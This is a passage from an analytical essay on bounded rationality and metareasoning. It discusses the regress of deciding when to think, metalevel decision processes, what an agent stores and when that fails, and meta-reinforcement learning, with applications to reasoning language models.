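In the prime number example, suppose the book of algorithms costs $60. Even if the book made the test free, the plan would be worth only $150 − $60 = $90, less than the $140 from testing straight away, so the agent can reject the book without opening it. A rough upper limit on the benefit of further thought is often enough to end the regress, though the agent must already know how to estimate that limit.

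In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects to solutions like Lipman's because real agents don't face infinitely many levels of decision. In his example, a person saving for retirement can choose how much to save (D₀), how to work that out (D₁), and how to choose a method for working it out (D₂). The effort of solving these problems rises quickly with each level, and the benefits soon shrink. He also cites Philippe Mongin's result that a related model has a solution only if deliberation leads to the same act whatever the state of the world, which would amount to a habit.

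Others have suggested that the agent can stop when it finds something good enough. Thorstad replies that the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look, and it could deliberate about those things too.

His own answer, level separation, is to judge each level by its own standard. An act is rational if it is the best act, and a way of deliberating is rational if it is the best way of deliberating, given the time and other resources it uses. Either can be rational when the other isn't. Agents face only the levels where they have real options, usually the lowest few, and they don't need one solution that covers every level.

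Thorstad illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People take longer over this puzzle than over similar ones with no tempting wrong answer, and they are less confident, so they seem to notice a risk of error. Thorstad argues that their answer and their calculation are irrational, but that their decision not to check may be rational, because checking every quick answer would take too much time and effort.

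Suppose quick answers are wrong 5% of the time, an error loses 10 points and a check loses 1. Checking every answer loses 1 point per answer and saves at most 0.5 on average. The best simple rule is therefore not to check, even though 5% of answers will be wrong.

The levels can also differ in the opposite way, as when a reasoning model repeats a correct calculation. The answer may be right and each step valid even though the rule that triggered the repetition is poor. Step 5 of the strong argument leaves no room for such differences, because it assumes that everything stored at every level is equally good or bad.

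### Thinking as a decision problem

Researchers have formalised the problem of working out, each time, whether to think, and solving it takes an extremely large amount of computation. A stored rule for when to think may therefore be a better substitute than it seems.

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, describe a metalevel Markov decision process, which applies the standard model of reinforcement learning to thinking itself. It has four parts:

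- The states are the agent's beliefs, b.
- The actions are computations, c, together with the option of stopping.
- A transition rule gives the probability that a computation will change the belief b into another belief b′.
- The reward for a computation is minus its cost. The reward for stopping is the expected value of the best plan, given what the agent believes by then.

A metalevel policy chooses a computation for each belief. The best one follows from the value of each belief:

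V(b) = max { value of acting on b, max over c of [ −cost(c) + E[ V(b′) ] ] }

The agent thinks before acting when it expects a higher net return from doing so than from acting at once. Suppose a savings account pays 5, and an investment fund pays either 0 or 12 with equal probability. If the agent acts at once, it should choose the fund, which pays 6 on average. Reading the fund's report first would reveal what the fund pays, so the agent could choose the better option and earn an average of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5, before subtracting the cost of reading. If reading costs 1, the agent should read, because 7.5 is more than 6. If reading costs 3, the agent should choose the fund without reading.

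Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP also treats thoughts as actions, but the only penalty for a thought is delay. The metalevel process assigns an explicit penalty to each computation, so it is better suited to analyzing whether a check is worth making.

The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. Suppose an agent can look up 30 facts before it chooses, and each is either favourable or unfavourable. At any moment, it may know a fact to be favourable, know it to be unfavourable, or not know, so there are 3³⁰ possible states of belief. An exact method that works out the best next step for every state must therefore cover about 200 trillion cases. Looking up every fact takes only 30 steps, so the agent would save a great deal of effort by doing that instead of working out which facts to look up.

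Skirzyński and colleagues note that exact methods quickly become impractical as problems grow, so researchers usually use reinforcement learning to find a metalevel policy. This policy is the kind of cache the strong version describes, and it can be very useful. Skirzyński's team turned learned policies into flowcharts and gave them to people making three kinds of multi-step decisions. The flowcharts improved planning in all three, and in a fourth experiment they helped more than training with feedback did. People planned better because they had a better rule to follow, though they hadn't worked it out themselves.

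Christopher Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, analyses agents for which time passes while they plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the agent either follows its current plan or spends the moment improving it. The best choice depends on the state of the world and how far the planning program has got. If the world has 100 states and the program passes through 1,000 stages, there are 100,000 combinations.

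In theory, this isn't hopeless. The work of solving the larger problem grows no faster than a fixed power of the work of running the planning program, such as its square or its cube. But Lin gives three reasons why an exact solution is impractical:

- It costs appreciably more than solving the original problem. The agent then has to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which is a further decision, and the regress returns.
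- Setting up the larger problem may require running the planning program to the end, by which time the agent has already solved the original problem.
- The analysis assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planning program will progress. If it doesn't, it has to learn this as well.

Lin's practical method compares acting now with thinking for one more step and then acting on the resulting plan for good. The value of computation is the difference in expected cost:

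VOC = Q(act now) − Q(think once more)

A positive value means that another step of thought should be worth taking. The agent repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still think for a long time if each step appears worthwhile. The method can miss thoughts that are useful only together, because if it takes two findings to change a decision, neither looks worthwhile alone. Lin reports that the approximations still did well in simulations, particularly where there was a lot to gain from deciding well when to think.

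An agent that tried to optimise every decision about when to think would use more computation on those decisions than it saved. Even a very good reasoner therefore needs some stored rule for when to think, so finding one in a language model isn't evidence of a defect, though the rule may still be a bad one.

### What an agent can store

Step 5 also speaks of "the cache" as if it were one thing. An agent can store at least four:

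- a conclusion, such as "this is worth having";
- a procedure for reaching conclusions;
- a rule for when to use the procedure and when to stop;
- values that the procedure takes as inputs.

A pupil who divides 1,001 by 7 for the first time hasn't stored the answer, 143. They have stored the long division procedure, a rule to use it when they see a division sign, and products that the procedure uses, such as 7 × 4 = 28. The pupil computes the answer anew, but it will be wrong if they remember 7 × 4 as 27, even if they follow the procedure correctly.

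These stored items fail in different circumstances. Suppose an agent learned to hoard a resource because hoarding gained it 10 and lost it 3, a net gain of 7. Hoarding now gains it only 1 and still loses it 3, a net loss of 2, so the agent should stop.

An agent that stored only the conclusion "hoarding is worthwhile" keeps hoarding, because that conclusion doesn't refer to the present gain. An agent that stored the procedure "subtract the cost from the gain" and applies it to present facts subtracts 3 from 1, gets −2 and stops. If it uses the remembered gain of 10 instead, it gets 7 and continues. Another agent may have the right procedure and access to the right facts, but recalculate only when the cost of hoarding rises. Because the cost is still 3, it doesn't recalculate and keeps hoarding.

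The table compares these agents after four separate changes to the original situation. In the last, hoarding begins to attract vermin that do 9 worth of damage to the agent's other property. The agent's procedure doesn't take this damage into account.

| What the agent has stored | Gain falls to 1 | Cost rises to 12 | Gain falls to 1 and cost rises to 4 | New damage of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True value of hoarding) | −2 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
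| The conclusion | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| The procedure, used on present facts | Stops | Stops | Stops | Goes on (gets 7) |
| The procedure and a remembered gain of 10 | Goes on (gets 7) | Stops | Goes on (gets 6) | Goes on (gets 7) |
| The procedure and a rule to use it only when the cost rises | Goes on | Stops | Stops | Goes on |

The agent that recalculates from present facts detects three of the four changes, while the agent with a stored conclusion detects none. Both depend on something stored, so what they store makes a large difference. But the agent that recalculates still misses the vermin. A better procedure would also search for side effects, and that search would depend on the agent's stored ideas about where side effects occur. The strong version is right here, because each improvement leaves some assumption that the agent doesn't examine.

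The agent with the remembered gain makes the same kind of mistake as the person who planned a walk to a café that had closed. Its arithmetic is correct, so someone who checked only the steps of its reasoning would find nothing wrong. More reasoning of the same kind wouldn't fix the mistake, because the agent would have to look up the gain again.

Similarly, a rule for when to reason depends on its cue, as the learned triggers in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid models did. The agent that waits for the cost to rise would do well if gains never changed, but when they do change, it can indefinitely repeat a mistake that it could correct in a single step.

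A written calculation doesn't show which of these agents produced it. After template collapse, a model can write fluent reasoning that hardly depends on the problem, so it may look like an agent applying a procedure but behave like one with a stored conclusion. An experimenter could tell the agents apart by changing the gain, the cost and then both, because each agent in the table has a different pattern of stopping and continuing. Most experiments with altered problems change one thing per problem, so they can show that a model failed to adjust but not which stored item was responsible.

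### Slow training that produces a fast learner

Research on meta-reinforcement learning shows that training by past reward can store a way of learning from new experience as well as fixed responses, which makes the strong version less convincing.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on long series of related tasks. At every step, each network received its own last action and the reward that followed. A model-free algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks, clearing its internal state before each one, so it could learn during a test only through changes in its activity.

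One task was a choice between two levers with unknown chances of giving a reward. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each, choosing the worse lever lost the network less reward than it lost two standard algorithms, though the network did not match the best possible method. These results come from the best five of 100 training settings. When the researchers withheld the reward from the network's input, its choices were no better than chance. The network was therefore using new evidence to adjust its choices within each episode, without changing its weights.

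Another task had 11 levers and allowed only five pulls. Among the first ten levers, a randomly placed target gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated the target's position, so 0.2 meant lever 2. Pulling the eleventh lever yielded 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others yielded 1.4. But an agent that pulled the eleventh lever once and then the target four times would collect 20.55 on average.

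The trained network did this, having learned to accept a smaller immediate reward in exchange for information. The target moved from one episode to the next, so training could not have stored which lever to pull. It had stored a procedure for finding the target, much as the pupil has stored long division.

The researchers also tested the network on the two-step task, which is similar to Keramati and colleagues' game but simpler. When a rare transition led to a reward, the network then switched to the action that usually led to the rewarded place, as a planner would, although its training was model-free.

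The researchers caution that other interpretations are possible. For example, the network may have learned a cue. The actions led to the same places with the same probabilities in every episode, so it could have stored "after a reward in the left-hand place, choose the left-hand action" without predicting anything. An observer could tell this rule from planning only if these transitions changed, because a planner that learned of the change would adjust and the rule would fail.

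What the network stores can also be wrong for a new task. In some training series, the two levers' chances of paying always added up to 100%, so every pull of one lever gave information about the other. Networks trained on such levers did very well with new pairs of the same kind, but they did worse than networks with ordinary training when the levers were independent. Suppose the left lever pays 60% of the time and the right one 90%. In training, a left lever that paid 60% of the time always came with a right lever that paid 40%, so the network has little reason to try the right one.

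This is a cache moved up a level, and it fails in the way the strong version predicts. The network now stores how the levers are related instead of which one is good, and it can't easily detect within an episode that this relation has changed. The limits aren't exact, however, since networks trained only on levers with 25% and 75% chances of reward also did well with a much wider range of chances, as long as they still added up to 100%.

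*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) introduced a similar method, which stores the learning algorithm in the slowly learned weights and the information it gathers about the current task in the network's activity. On small problems, the trained network performed nearly as well as algorithms that people had designed and proved to be good.

Whether such a network is a learner or a habit depends partly on how we describe it. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) points out that it is also a single model-free policy for a problem in which only the identity of the current task is hidden. Both descriptions are accurate. If we describe the network as a policy, everything it does is a stored response to its history of actions and rewards, as step 4 of the argument requires, and it still finds the target lever.

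In principle, the stored response could be as good as any learner's. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the learned algorithm approximates the best possible policy for the range of tasks in training if the network is expressive enough and training finds the best weights. Training is rarely guaranteed to find them, and the result doesn't cover tasks outside that range.

The brain may contain a similar arrangement. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick propose that slow learning driven by dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to work as a fast learning system of its own. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that the model accounts for a range of experimental findings, and describes a later extension in which the network uses its own model of the environment to learn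 from imagined experience. If the theory is right, the kind of slow learning psychologists associate with habit also builds some of the flexibility they contrast with habit.

A reasoning model resembles these networks in that its weights stay fixed while it answers, and its growing chain of thought holds its results so far. The resemblance is weaker for feedback, because the lever-pulling network received a reward after every pull and failed without it, while a reasoning model usually gets no outside signal about whether a step was right. Meta-reinforcement learning shows that training with rewards can store a flexible procedure in a network, but it does not show that rewarding final answers in mathematics has done so.

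### The versions that survive

The claim that something stored always decides is true but trivial.

Recomputing from present facts detects changes that a stored conclusion misses, and the network with 11 levers could not have found the target any other way. If an agent's main weakness is outdated judgements about what is useful, recomputing them is a real remedy. For example, an agent that once valued hoarding for good reasons can stop valuing it when those reasons no longer hold.

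An agent that recomputes still depends on its cache. It relies less on stored conclusions and more on its procedure, its inputs and its sense of when to think. Errors in these are often rarer but affect more answers. In long division, a pupil who misremembers 7 × 4 gets some problems wrong, but bringing down the wrong digit each time makes nearly all of them wrong. A language model that learns one faulty rule for when to stop reasoning may apply it to every question.

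Errors at a higher level can also be harder for the agent to find. The agent that reconsiders hoarding only when the cost rises has no cue to reconsider that rule. It could store another rule for reviewing its cues, but that rule would need a cue too. The strong version is most convincing on this point, which agrees with Lipman's remark that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. Correction may then have to come from outside, through an instruction, a new reward or another agent that notices the falling gain.

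The strong version therefore holds only as a conditional claim. Recomputing moves an agent's dependence on stored results up a level, which does harm when what is stored there doesn't respond to a change that matters. Applying this to a language model requires specifying what is stored and what changes. For example, a model might apply its procedures flexibly to new numbers but still follow a checking rule that ignores whether the answer is in doubt.
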